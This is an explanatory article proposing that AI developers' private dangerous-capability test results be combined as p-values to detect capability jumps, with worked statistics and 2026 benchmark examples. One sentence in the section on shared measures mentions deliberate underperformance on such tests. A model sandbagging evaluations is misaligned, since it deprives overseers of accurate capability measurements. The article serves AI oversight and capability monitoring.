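# Combining p-values from AI developers' private dangerous-capability tests when the tests are correlated

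## Dangerous-capability tests, p-values and the case for a joint test

Combining p-values lets researchers draw one conclusion from several tests even when the underlying data can't be pooled. They have used this method for decades in meta-analysis, which combines results from different studies. It could also help with AI safety, because the companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities but keep most of the data private. Each company could report only its p-value. A coordinator could then combine the p-values to judge whether there has been a capability jump, meaning that capability has risen above a baseline by more than a margin fixed in advance.

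Combining p-values is simple when the tests are independent. AI developers' tests rarely are, because companies share benchmarks and testing methods. Their results can therefore rise together by chance, and a coordinator who ignores this may raise false alarms too often.

### Who runs the tests, and what stays private

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping someone make a biological weapon. Many of these evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks called items. A model's score also depends on the elicitation pipeline: the prompts, tools, scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in steps), compute budget and grading that testers use to draw out its best performance.

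Developers run many of these tests themselves. Leading companies have committed to regular testing, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) explain in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting the results. The tests are a key part of the companies' safety policies, their voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Several companies publish results in "model reports" or "system cards" when they release a model.

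Outside evaluators, including governments, also test models. Researchers at the nonprofit METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results for public models on skills that could speed up AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023, in fields that include cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Models completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024. The figure had reached 50% according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

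Much of the detail behind such figures never becomes public. AISI wrote its own chemistry and biology question sets, each with more than 280 open-ended questions, and withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. McCaslin and colleagues found that companies' model reports often omit basic facts about method. Some companies use privately developed tests with little documentation, or alter a published benchmark without clearly explaining the changes.

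Competition is another reason for secrecy, and it limits what even evaluators with inside access can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A coordinator who asked several rivals for item-by-item results would probably meet similar resistance.

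### What a p-value measures

Suppose an older model solves 40% of the items of a certain kind, and the developer has set the margin at 10 percentage points. A capability jump then means a true success rate above 50%. The developer gives its new model 20 fresh items, and the model solves 14.

The *null hypothesis* is the claim that the test is designed to refute, which here is that the new model's true success rate is at most 50%. At exactly 50%, each item is like the flip of a fair coin. There are 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of 20 flips, and 60,460 of them contain at least 14 heads. The *p-value* is the chance of doing at least this well by luck, which is 60,460/1,048,576, or about 0.058. A true success rate below 50% would make 14 or more correct answers less likely, so 0.058 is the highest this chance can be under the null hypothesis.

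A p-value is a number that, if the null hypothesis is true, falls at or below any level *a* with probability at most *a*. A p-value of 0.058 therefore means that luck alone would give a result at least this good no more than 5.8% of the time. It is not the chance that the model has made no jump, because calculating that chance would require further assumptions about how common jumps are.

The developer rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a level chosen beforehand, often 0.05. With 20 items that takes 15 correct answers, for which the p-value is 0.021. Two numbers describe how well such a test works:

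- The *false-alarm rate* is the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. Here it is at most 2.1%, comfortably under the stated 5%, because scores come in whole items and 14 correct answers just miss the mark. A test or rule whose false-alarm rate never exceeds the stated level is *valid*.
- *Power* is the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is false. If the new model's true success rate is 65%, it will solve 15 or more of the 20 items only about 25% of the time.

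So this small test would miss a rise from 40% to 65% about three times in four. More items would help, but good items take a lot of work to write, and some evaluations consist of a few long tasks.

### Why several weak results can make one strong one

Suppose five developers each run this test on their own new model, using different sets of 20 items, and every model has a true success rate of 65%. A typical score is 13 out of 20, which gives a p-value of 0.132. If all five developers get that score, none can reject its null hypothesis, and each developer's model report would record no significant gain.

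Pooling the answers gives stronger evidence and more power. The five models solved 65 of 100 items, and fair coin flips would do at least that well with a probability of only 0.0018. A test on 100 items at the 0.05 level requires 59 correct answers. Models with a true success rate of 65% would reach that threshold about 91% of the time, compared with 25% for one developer's test alone.

The joint test addresses the *global null*, the hypothesis that no developer's model has made a capability jump. If we reject the global null, we conclude that at least one model has made a jump, but we don't learn which.

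Pooling the answers would require data that developers refuse to share. A *combination rule*, a formula that turns several p-values into one, needs only the p-values. Stouffer's rule, a standard one, turns five p-values of 0.132 into a joint p-value of about 0.006. This is higher than the 0.0018 from the pooled answers, but still far below 0.05.

A cruder rule would sound the alarm whenever any single developer's test rejects. In this example, it would catch the gain about 75% of the time, but its false-alarm rate would be about 10%, because any of the five tests could reject by chance. If each test used its full 5% allowance, the rate would be 23%. A combination rule keeps the overall false-alarm rate at the level the coordinator chose, provided its assumptions hold.

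The most important assumption behind both Stouffer's 0.006 and the 10% above is *independence*. Two tests are independent if the result of one does not change the probabilities for the other, as with flips of two different coins. If five developers ran the same 20 items and their models shared every lucky guess, five p-values of 0.132 would provide no more evidence than one, and the correct joint p-value would still be 0.132. Real tests fall somewhere between independence and this complete dependence.

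A joint test is also not always better than separate ones. If one developer has a p-value of 0.021 and the other four each have 0.5, Stouffer's rule gives about 0.18, so the combined result is not significant even though one developer's was. Combining is most useful when several developers make modest gains at about the same time. Such simultaneous gains are plausible because the companies draw on the same published research and similar hardware, but they are not certain.

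### Where the idea comes from

The procedure is borrowed from disease surveillance. Hospitals, laboratories and insurers each see part of an outbreak, but are often unwilling to share even total case counts, which could reveal their market share or make them look worse than their rivals. In *Federated Epidemic Surveillance*, Lyu, Rosenfeld and Wilder (2024) proposed that each institution test for a rise in its own cases and share only a statistic such as the p-value, which a health authority would combine with the others using meta-analysis. Their reason, as above, was that a trend that is faint in each institution's records may be clear in all of them together. AI developers have similar motives for secrecy, though benchmark scores are a different kind of data from case counts.

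### The 2026 proposals for shared measures

On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each new piece of text, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the pieces that did come next. A lower value means better prediction. Pachocki suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior.

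He also published OpenAI's own figures, and acknowledged that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, each scored on the same text from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had held out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

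On November 30 OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they did not say where to set the first limit, who would check that labs comply, or what would happen if a lab did not.

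Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 described in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The first is that loss reflects only pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and misses gains from reinforcement learning, when it later practises tasks and receives feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. The second drawback is that a developer could easily worsen its loss figure without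 weakening the model. The third is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions.

Scores are also hard to compare between companies, a difficulty Pachocki had listed himself, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Model families differ in their training data and in how they split text into pieces, and both affect the score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this tolerable at first, since how each company's models change relative to their own predecessors matters most early on.

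A p-value suits that kind of comparison. Each developer can test its new model against its own baseline, on its own items, and the p-values can still be combined. This works because, on any benchmark, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability of a p-value at or below a given threshold is no greater than that threshold. A p-value does not show how large a gain is, but it can come from a test of the finished model, after reinforcement learning. Kaplan wants developers to track capability at that stage as well as loss. Deliberate underperformance is still possible, as it is with perplexity.

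An alternative would be to give outsiders wider access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. If every developer did this and let the evaluators pool what they saw, analysing the data directly would be better than combining p-values. The redactions in METR's assessment suggest that pooling across rivals would be harder to secure than access.

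### The procedure in order

No known publication describes AI developers combining p-values in this way, so the procedure is a proposal. Theorems support its guarantees about false alarms under stated assumptions. The evidence that it can find weak signals in practice comes from other fields. Numbers such as those for the five developers above are illustrations.

The coordinator could be a government institute or an outside evaluator. It should agree on the first five steps with the developers before anyone sees a result, because choices made afterwards can bias the outcome.

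1. State the null hypothesis: which capability, which baseline and what margin.
2. Specify the local test by which each developer will turn its private results into one p-value.
3. Choose a combination rule and the highest acceptable false-alarm rate.
4. Find out which benchmarks and which parts of the elicitation pipelines the developers share, and estimate, if possible, how strongly their results move together by chance.
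5. Correct the rule for that correlation or, if nobody can estimate it, switch to a rule that is valid under arbitrary dependence, which means with no assumption at all about how the p-values are related.
6. Have each developer run its test and report its p-value, along with the few facts about the test that the coordinator needs.
7. Combine the p-values, compare the result with the chosen level, and publish the decision on the global null together with what it implies for the developers.

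## Stating the null hypothesis and computing each developer's p-value

Before a developer can compute a p-value, it has to agree with the coordinator on the claim it is testing. The coordinator learns almost nothing when a developer refutes the most obvious claim, that the new model is no better than the last one, because that claim is nearly always false.

### Why the null hypothesis needs a margin

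New models usually show some improvement over their predecessors across a whole suite of tests, though not always on every test. The security company Irregular reported in *FrontierCyber* that successive generations of several model families had made measurable gains on its suite of hacking challenges. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that model scored 0.528 on a test of predicting which variants of a virus shell will package successfully, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.529.

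A large benchmark will detect improvements too small to matter. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed published scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and found that a gap of 1.5 percentage points between two models was statistically significant even after correcting for 36 comparisons. If five developers each tested for any improvement on benchmarks of that size, the joint test would reject the global null after almost every round of releases.

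The remedy is a margin, *d*. The null hypothesis becomes:

new model's true success rate − baseline ≤ *d*

A small p-value is then evidence that the gain is larger than *d*. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, defines a margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and uses 2 points for accuracy. According to *Analysis of two Binomial Proportions in Non-inferiority Confirmatory Trials* (2022), medical researchers use margins of 10 or 15 points, and sometimes 5, in trials that test whether a new treatment is acceptably close to an old one.

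Neither field's numbers apply to dangerous capabilities, so the coordinator would have to rely on expert judgment. OpenAI did something similar when it surveyed 14 outside experts to help set thresholds for its new biology tests. The benchmark must also be hard enough that a new model could improve on the old one by more than the margin. If the old model already solves 90% of the items, for example, the new model cannot gain 15 points.

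### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the developer's previous model. Running both models on the same items removes much of the noise. But small gains add up. Three successive releases that each gain 10 points would gain 30 in total, yet none would exceed a 15-point margin over its predecessor.

A second option is to compare the new model with the developer's own trend. The null hypothesis is then that the new model scores at most *d* above what earlier releases predict. This suits a coordinator who worries about acceleration, but the prediction has its own error. Suppose a developer releases four models at equal intervals, and their scores are independent with the same standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). If a straight line fitted to the first three scores is used to predict the fourth, the gap between the fourth score and the prediction has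 a standard error about 29% larger than that of the gap between two successive models, even if progress does follow a straight line. Past scores are also often not comparable. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows steady gains over 18 months on a fixed set of tasks, but the scaffolding changed during that time.

With a fixed threshold, developers don't have to rerun old models. On TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures, OpenAI uses a threshold of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%. But comparing a score with a fixed threshold shows the level of a capability rather than a jump in it. Once one model has passed the threshold, most later models will too, and the joint test will keep rejecting the null hypothesis.

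The previous model is the best default baseline for detecting jumps. A coordinator could add a separate test against a fixed threshold to catch gains that build up slowly.

### The local test, step by step

The formulas below come from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, with the margin added.

1. Run the old and new models on the same *n* items, with the same elicitation pipeline and over the same period. If a model attempts an item several times, average the attempts into one score between 0 and 1.
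2. For each item *i*, subtract the old model's score from the new model's to get a difference *Dᵢ*. The average of these differences, *D̄*, is the estimated gain.
3. Sort related items into clusters. Within each cluster, add up the values of *Dᵢ* − *D̄* and square the total. Add the squares together, take the square root and divide by *n*. The result is the clustered standard error, *SE*.
4. Compute the z-score, *z* = (*D̄* − *d*) / *SE*. It measures how many standard errors the gain lies above the margin.
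5. The p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable is at least *z*. The test is one-sided, because only a gain above the margin counts as evidence against the null hypothesis.

Using the same items for both models helps because an item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and subtracting the scores cancels this shared difficulty. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance (the square of the standard error). The benefit varies widely. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) compared models' scores on the same 100 questions before and after extra training, and found paired standard errors between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones.

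Clustering matters because related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. TroubleshootingBench is also clustered, with three questions on each of 52 procedures. If its 156 questions were independent, GPT-6 Astra's score would be 3.0 standard errors above the experts' threshold, for a p-value of 0.001. If the model always got the three questions on a procedure all right or all wrong, the z-score would be only 1.7 and the p-value 0.04. The actual correlation is somewhere between these extremes, and both p-values ignore the uncertainty in a threshold based on 12 people.

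Outcomes of repeated attempts at one item are also correlated. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that, in METR's data, all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, against about 60% if the runs were independent. Ten attempts at one item therefore give less information than one attempt at each of ten items. Step 1 still averages repeated attempts because this reduces noise. In Miller's example of 198 questions of evenly spread difficulty, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest gain that the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to about 7, by his formula.

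### An example: GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber

FrontierCyber tests whether models can break into real software and devices without being told where the weaknesses are. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges (15.0%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38.1%), a gain of 23.0 percentage points.

Neither Irregular nor OpenAI published which challenges each model solved, so outsiders can only treat the two scores as unpaired. The variance of each score is its success rate times its failure rate, divided by 226. Adding the two variances and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.0 points for the gain. The result then depends heavily on the margin:

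| Margin | z-score | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5.7 | 0.000000005 |
| 10 points | 3.2 | 0.0006 |
| 15 points | 2.0 | 0.023 |
| 20 points | 0.75 | 0.23 |

At the 0.05 level, the test rejects the null hypothesis for any margin up to about 16 points. A margin also reduces the test's power. If the true gain were 23 points, a suite of this size would reject the null hypothesis with a 15-point margin only about 64% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 350 challenges with that margin, compared with about 40 with no margin.

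The paired results are private, but the totals limit what they could be. GPT-6 Astra solved 52 more challenges than GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra solved all 34 challenges that Sol solved, plus 52 others, the paired standard error is 2.8 points and the z-score against a 15-point margin rises to 2.9. If Astra solved none of those 34, the standard error is 4.6 points and the z-score falls to 1.7. The p-value therefore lies between 0.002 and 0.041, probably towards the lower end, because models tend to succeed on the same items. Anyone with the item-by-item results could compute the exact p-value and disclose only that number.

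Clustering could instead increase the standard error. FrontierCyber combines various systems with various objectives, so several challenges may involve the same phone or database. A standard error 22% larger than the unpaired one would raise the p-value at the 15-point margin above 0.05.

The gain also varied by difficulty. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges. The overall gain would have been larger on a suite with more easy challenges, so a margin means little unless the mix of items is fixed.

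Comparing the new model with an old published score would have been misleading. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 19 of 197 challenges (9.6%) on an earlier version of the suite. Using this figure as the baseline would raise the z-score against the 15-point margin from 2.0 to 3.5. Irregular warns that scores are comparable only if models are tested on the same version at the same time, because challenges can become easier as vulnerabilities become public.

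### Exact tests for small benchmarks

The z-score method assumes that the average difference follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks for which they knew the true success rate. With 100 items, nominal 95% confidence intervals for a single model's score missed the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and they missed it more often on smaller benchmarks. Standard intervals also failed for clustered items and for comparisons between two models. The researchers advise against the method below a few hundred items but don't give an exact cutoff.

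They mainly recommend Bayesian intervals, whose coverage was accurate on average over the success rates they simulated. A valid p-value requires a stricter guarantee that holds whatever the true success rates are. Exact tests provide this guarantee by calculating the probabilities directly.

With a margin of zero, the standard choice is the exact McNemar test, which ignores items that both models solve or both fail. If the models are equally good, each remaining item is as likely to favour one as the other, like a fair coin flip. The one-sided p-value is the probability that one flip per remaining item gives at least as many heads as there are items that only the new model solved. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) used this one-sided test to compare two methods of passing information between language models.

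OpenAI's Sandbox Bench needs such a test because it has only 22 challenges, all about breaking through software barriers. GPT-6 Astra solved ten and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved one. If GPT-6 Astra also solved that one, the models differ on nine challenges, all in GPT-6 Astra's favour, and the p-value is 1/512, or 0.002. If GPT-6 Astra missed it, the models differ on eleven challenges, ten of them in GPT-6 Astra's favour, and the p-value is 0.006.

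A positive margin makes the p-value harder to compute, because many combinations of success rates are consistent with the null hypothesis and each gives a different probability. The p-value is the highest of these probabilities. *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* (2026) applies the same principle to studies of cause and effect, rejecting a null hypothesis only if the data justify rejecting every pattern consistent with it.

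On Sandbox Bench, the new model's 10 successes and the old model's 21 failures make 31 out of 44 results that point towards a gain. If the true gain is at most 15 points, the expected number is at most 22 × 1.15 = 25.3. A theorem that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956 implies that a count of 31 or more is most likely when all 44 results have the same probability, here 25.3/44 or 57.5%. The chance of such a count is then 0.054. The unpaired z-score method gives 0.012, so it would reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level, while the exact test would not. On FrontierCyber, which has ten times as many items, the exact test gives about 0.047 against a 15-point margin, compared with 0.023 from the z-score method.

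This exact test assumes that the results are independent once the items are fixed, and its conclusion applies only to those items. The clustered z-score treats the items as a sample from a larger population of similar ones. The US standards institute NIST calls accuracy on the fixed items "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across the larger population "generalized accuracy", and urges evaluators to state which one they are estimating.

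Exact tests tend to be conservative, meaning that their false-alarm rate is below the stated level. One reason, as in the earlier 20-item test, is that scores come in whole items. Suppose two models' results differ on ten items. If the new model does better on eight of them, the McNemar p-value is 0.055, and if it does better on nine, the p-value is 0.011. A test at the 0.05 level therefore needs at least nine, and its true false-alarm rate is 1.1%. If the results differ on only four items, the p-value is at least 0.0625, so the test cannot reject the null hypothesis.

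A popular adjustment, the mid-p-value, counts only half the probability of the result that actually occurred. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) uses it because exact tests have poor power in small samples, but notes that it no longer guarantees a limit on false alarms. Eight out of ten would have a mid-p-value of 0.033 and lead to a rejection, which raises the false-alarm rate to 5.5%. The ordinary exact p-value is safer for a joint test because it stays valid, though it loses some power.

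### What to fix before testing

Some researchers already guard against choices made after the results are in. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) put its planned comparisons in writing before the main runs and labelled the later ones exploratory. Developers should likewise settle at least these points with the coordinator in advance:

- **Items.** The agreement should cover the version of the benchmark, the grading method and the clusters. OpenAI changed how it graded SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software flaws, after the GPT-5.6 Sol system card. A new grader is acceptable if it scores both models.
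- **Baseline and margin.** On FrontierCyber, a developer could turn a p-value of 0.023 into one of 0.23 by raising the margin from 15 points to 20.
- **Scaffold.** Irregular's report on GPT-5.6 Sol used the success rate of whichever scaffold performed best. If a developer tries five scaffolds on the new model and one on the old, luck alone will favour the new model. Both models need the same selection rule, and a better scaffold can look like a better model even without such selection.
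- **Number of attempts.** Average success over four attempts and success in at least one of four are different measures, and can show different gains.
- **Stopping rule.** A developer that tests at the 0.05 level halfway through the items, and again at the end if the first test fails, has a false-alarm rate of about 8%. It should either wait until the planned number of items is complete or use a method designed for repeated looks.

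## Fisher's, Stouffer's and Edgington's rules for independent tests

Once the developers have reported their p-values, the coordinator has to turn them into one. Statisticians have proposed more than a dozen formulas for this. The three below are simple enough to check by hand, yet they can lead to opposite decisions. Two invented sets of results from four developers show how:

- **Example A, four weak signals:** 0.04, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30.
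- **Example B, one strong signal:** 0.002, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

All three rules rely on the fact that if a developer's true gain exactly equals the margin, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This is exactly true for continuous test results and roughly true for scores on large benchmarks. If the tests are also independent, the coordinator can calculate how often chance alone would produce a set of p-values at least as extreme as the one reported.

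When a true gain is below the margin, the p-value tends to be higher than when the gain equals the margin. Raising an input never lowers the joint p-value under any of the three rules, so these higher p-values can only make false alarms rarer. All three rules are therefore valid for independent tests. Yoon, Baik and colleagues (2021), in *Powerful p-value combination methods to detect incomplete association*, tested Fisher's and Stouffer's rules by simulation. At the 0.05 level, both rules' false-alarm rates stayed between 4.9% and 5.1%, whether they combined 2 p-values or 100.

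### Fisher's rule

The statistician Ronald Fisher multiplied the p-values together. The product is not itself a p-value, because multiplying several numbers below 1 gives a small result even when nothing has happened. To find out how small is surprising, Fisher took logarithms:

*X* = −2 (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

If *p* is uniform between 0 and 1, then −2 ln *p* exceeds *x* exactly when *p* is below *e*^(−*x*/2), which happens with probability *e*^(−*x*/2). So −2 ln *p* has a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. A sum of independent chi-squared variables is also chi-squared, with degrees of freedom equal to the sum of theirs. Fisher's statistic *X*, the sum of −2 ln *p* over *N* developers, therefore has a chi-squared distribution with 2*N* degrees of freedom. The joint p-value is the probability that such a variable is at least as large as the observed *X*.

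Because 2*N* is even, this probability has a short formula. Write *P* for the product of the p-values and *L* for −ln *P*:

joint p-value = *P* × [1 + *L* + *L*²/2! + … + *L*^(*N*−1)/(*N*−1)!]

In Example A the product is 0.00018, *L* is 8.62 and the bracket is 153.6, so the joint p-value is 0.028. In Example B the product is 0.00024, the bracket is 140.6 and the joint p-value is 0.034. Fisher's rule rejects the global null at the 0.05 level in both cases.

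### Stouffer's rule and its weights

The sociologist Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues published their rule in 1949, in a study of American soldiers. It converts each p-value back into a z-score, reversing the last step of the local test. Under the null hypothesis each z-score is standard normal. The sum of *N* independent ones is normal with variance *N*, so dividing by √*N* makes it standard normal again:

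*Z* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ) / √*N*

The z-scores in Example A are 1.75, 1.28, 1.04 and 0.52. They add up to 4.59, which gives *Z* = 2.30 and a joint p-value of 0.011. In Example B they are 2.88, 0.25, 0 and −0.25. The last three add up to zero, so *Z* = 1.44 and the joint p-value is 0.075, which is not significant at the 0.05 level.

Some developers will have larger benchmarks than others, and their results deserve more weight. The weighted version is:

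*Z* = (*w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ) / √(*w*₁² + … + *w*ₙ²)

In Stouffer's rule, the natural weight for each developer is one divided by the developer's standard error. Pawel, Roos and Held (2025), in *Combined P-value Functions for Compatible Effect Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, point out that the rule then matches fixed-effect meta-analysis, the standard method of averaging estimates weighted by their precision. If test items are equally noisy across developers, the weight is proportional to the square root of the number of items.

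Suppose the developer with the p-value of 0.04 in Example A used four times as many items as each of the others. Its weight is then 2 and the others each have weight 1, so the joint p-value falls from 0.011 to 0.008. If the developer with the p-value of 0.30 had the larger benchmark instead, the joint p-value would be 0.027. The coordinator should therefore fix the weights before seeing any results.

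### Edgington's rule

In 1972, Eugene Edgington proposed adding the p-values. A low sum *s* is evidence against the global null. Two independent uniform p-values are the coordinates of a random point in a square with sides of length 1. If *s* is at most 1, the points whose coordinates add up to *s* or less form a triangle in one corner with area *s*²/2. With *N* p-values, the square becomes an *N*-dimensional cube, and the joint p-value is the volume of the corner, *s*^*N*/*N*!, where *N*! is 1 × 2 × … × *N*.

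In Example A the p-values add up to 0.59, so the joint p-value is 0.59⁴/24, or 0.005.

If *s* is above 1, parts of the corner stick out of the cube and have to come off. The full formula, the Irwin–Hall distribution, is:

joint p-value = (1/*N*!) × [*s*^*N* − *N*(*s*−1)^*N* + C(*N*,2)(*s*−2)^*N* − …]

C(*N*,2) is the number of ways to choose two of the *N* p-values, and the series stops before the number in brackets turns negative. In Example B, the p-values sum to 1.502, so the first term is 0.212. Subtracting the correction of 0.011 gives a joint p-value of 0.20.

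*A comparison of combined p-value functions for meta-analysis* (Held, Hofmann and Pawel, 2025) replaces this formula with a normal approximation for a dozen or more p-values. With only four developers, the exact formula is better, because the approximation would give 0.007 in Example A instead of 0.005.

### Why the rules disagree

| | Fisher | Stouffer | Edgington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A (0.04, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30) | 0.028 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
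| Example B (0.002, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6) | 0.034 | 0.075 | 0.20 |

Edgington's rule gives the strongest result in Example A and the weakest in Example B, while Fisher's does the opposite. This happens because changing a single p-value affects each rule's combined result by a different amount.

The negative logarithm grows without limit as a p-value approaches zero, so the smallest p-value can dominate Fisher's sum. In Example B, the p-value of 0.002 contributes three quarters of *X*. If that p-value were a thousand times smaller, Fisher's joint p-value would fall from 0.034 to 0.0002 and Stouffer's from 0.075 to 0.011. Edgington's would fall only from 0.2015 to 0.2005, because the sum of the p-values would drop by just 0.002.

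With four developers and a significance level of 0.05, Fisher's rule rejects whenever a single p-value is below about 0.0004, even if the other three are 1. Edgington's rule cannot reject if two of the four p-values are above 0.53, however small the others are. When all four p-values are equal, however, Edgington's rule rejects at 0.26 or below, while Stouffer's requires 0.205 or below and Fisher's 0.144 or below.

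Edgington's rule can even give a lower p-value than pooling the data when the developers' results agree. In the earlier example of five developers who each had a p-value of 0.132, Fisher's rule gives 0.027, Stouffer's 0.006 and Edgington's 0.001, compared with 0.0018 from the pooled answers. The pooled test depends only on the total score, whereas Edgington's result also depends on how evenly the developers contributed to it.

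The choice of rule can matter just as much with real data. Held and colleagues combined seven trials of corticosteroids for hospital patients with COVID-19. The largest trial, with 1,007 of the 1,703 patients, showed a clear benefit, while two trials with fewer than 30 patients each had estimates in the opposite direction. The combined two-sided p-value was 0.003 with Fisher's rule and 0.18 with Edgington's, which gave the small trials as much weight as the large one. Fixed-effect meta-analysis, which weights trials by precision, gave 0.0001.

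The rules also differ in how they treat opposite results. Suppose one developer reports a p-value of 0.01 and another reports 0.99. Under Stouffer's and Edgington's rules the two results cancel out, giving a combined p-value of 0.5. Fisher's rule gives 0.056, because small p-values affect it more than large ones. This is arguably an advantage when testing for dangerous capabilities, since one company's lack of progress does not make another company's model any safer.

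### Which rule has the most power

No rule is best in every situation. Allan Birnbaum proved in 1954 that any rule whose combined p-value never rises when one of its inputs falls is the best possible against some alternative to the null hypothesis. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) builds on this result by working out which alternative suits each rule.

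Their tool was the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It says that the most powerful test compares how probable the data are under the alternative and under the null. For independent p-values this means multiplying together the heights of the alternative's probability curve, or equivalently adding their logarithms. The shape of the curve then determines the rule:

- If the curve is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1), with *a* between 0 and 1, it rises without limit near zero. Its logarithm is a multiple of ln *p* plus a constant, so the best test is Fisher's.
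- If every z-score is normal and shifted upwards by the same amount, the logarithm is a multiple of *z* plus a constant, and the best test is Stouffer's.
- If the curve is proportional to *e*^(−*bp*), with *b* above 0, it slopes down gently from a finite height. The logarithm is a multiple of *p* plus a constant, and the best test is Edgington's.

The local test in the previous section produces approximately normal z-scores. Stouffer's rule is therefore the natural choice if every developer's true gain is the same number of standard errors above the margin. If the gains are equal in percentage points but the standard errors differ, the weighted version is best.

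That equality is a strong assumption. The table shows each rule's approximate power at the 0.05 level when the same total signal is divided among four developers in different ways. Each developer's signal is the distance between the true gain and the margin, in standard errors.

| True signals | Fisher | Stouffer | Edgington |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 64% | 60% |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 75% | 64% | 41% |
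| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 92% | 64% | 19% |

The power of Stouffer's rule depends only on the total signal, so it is the same in every row. Stouffer's rule is slightly more powerful when the signals are equal, but Fisher's rule is much more powerful when they are concentrated. The power of Edgington's rule could not exceed about 19% in the last row even if the one signal were infinitely strong, because the three uninformative p-values would still have to add up to less than 1.05.

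Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated t-tests. They combined two, four or eight tests that had a real effect, then added as many as 30 that had none. All the methods had similar power at first. As they added tests with no effect, the power of Stouffer's rule fell rapidly, with or without weights, while that of Fisher's fell relatively slowly.

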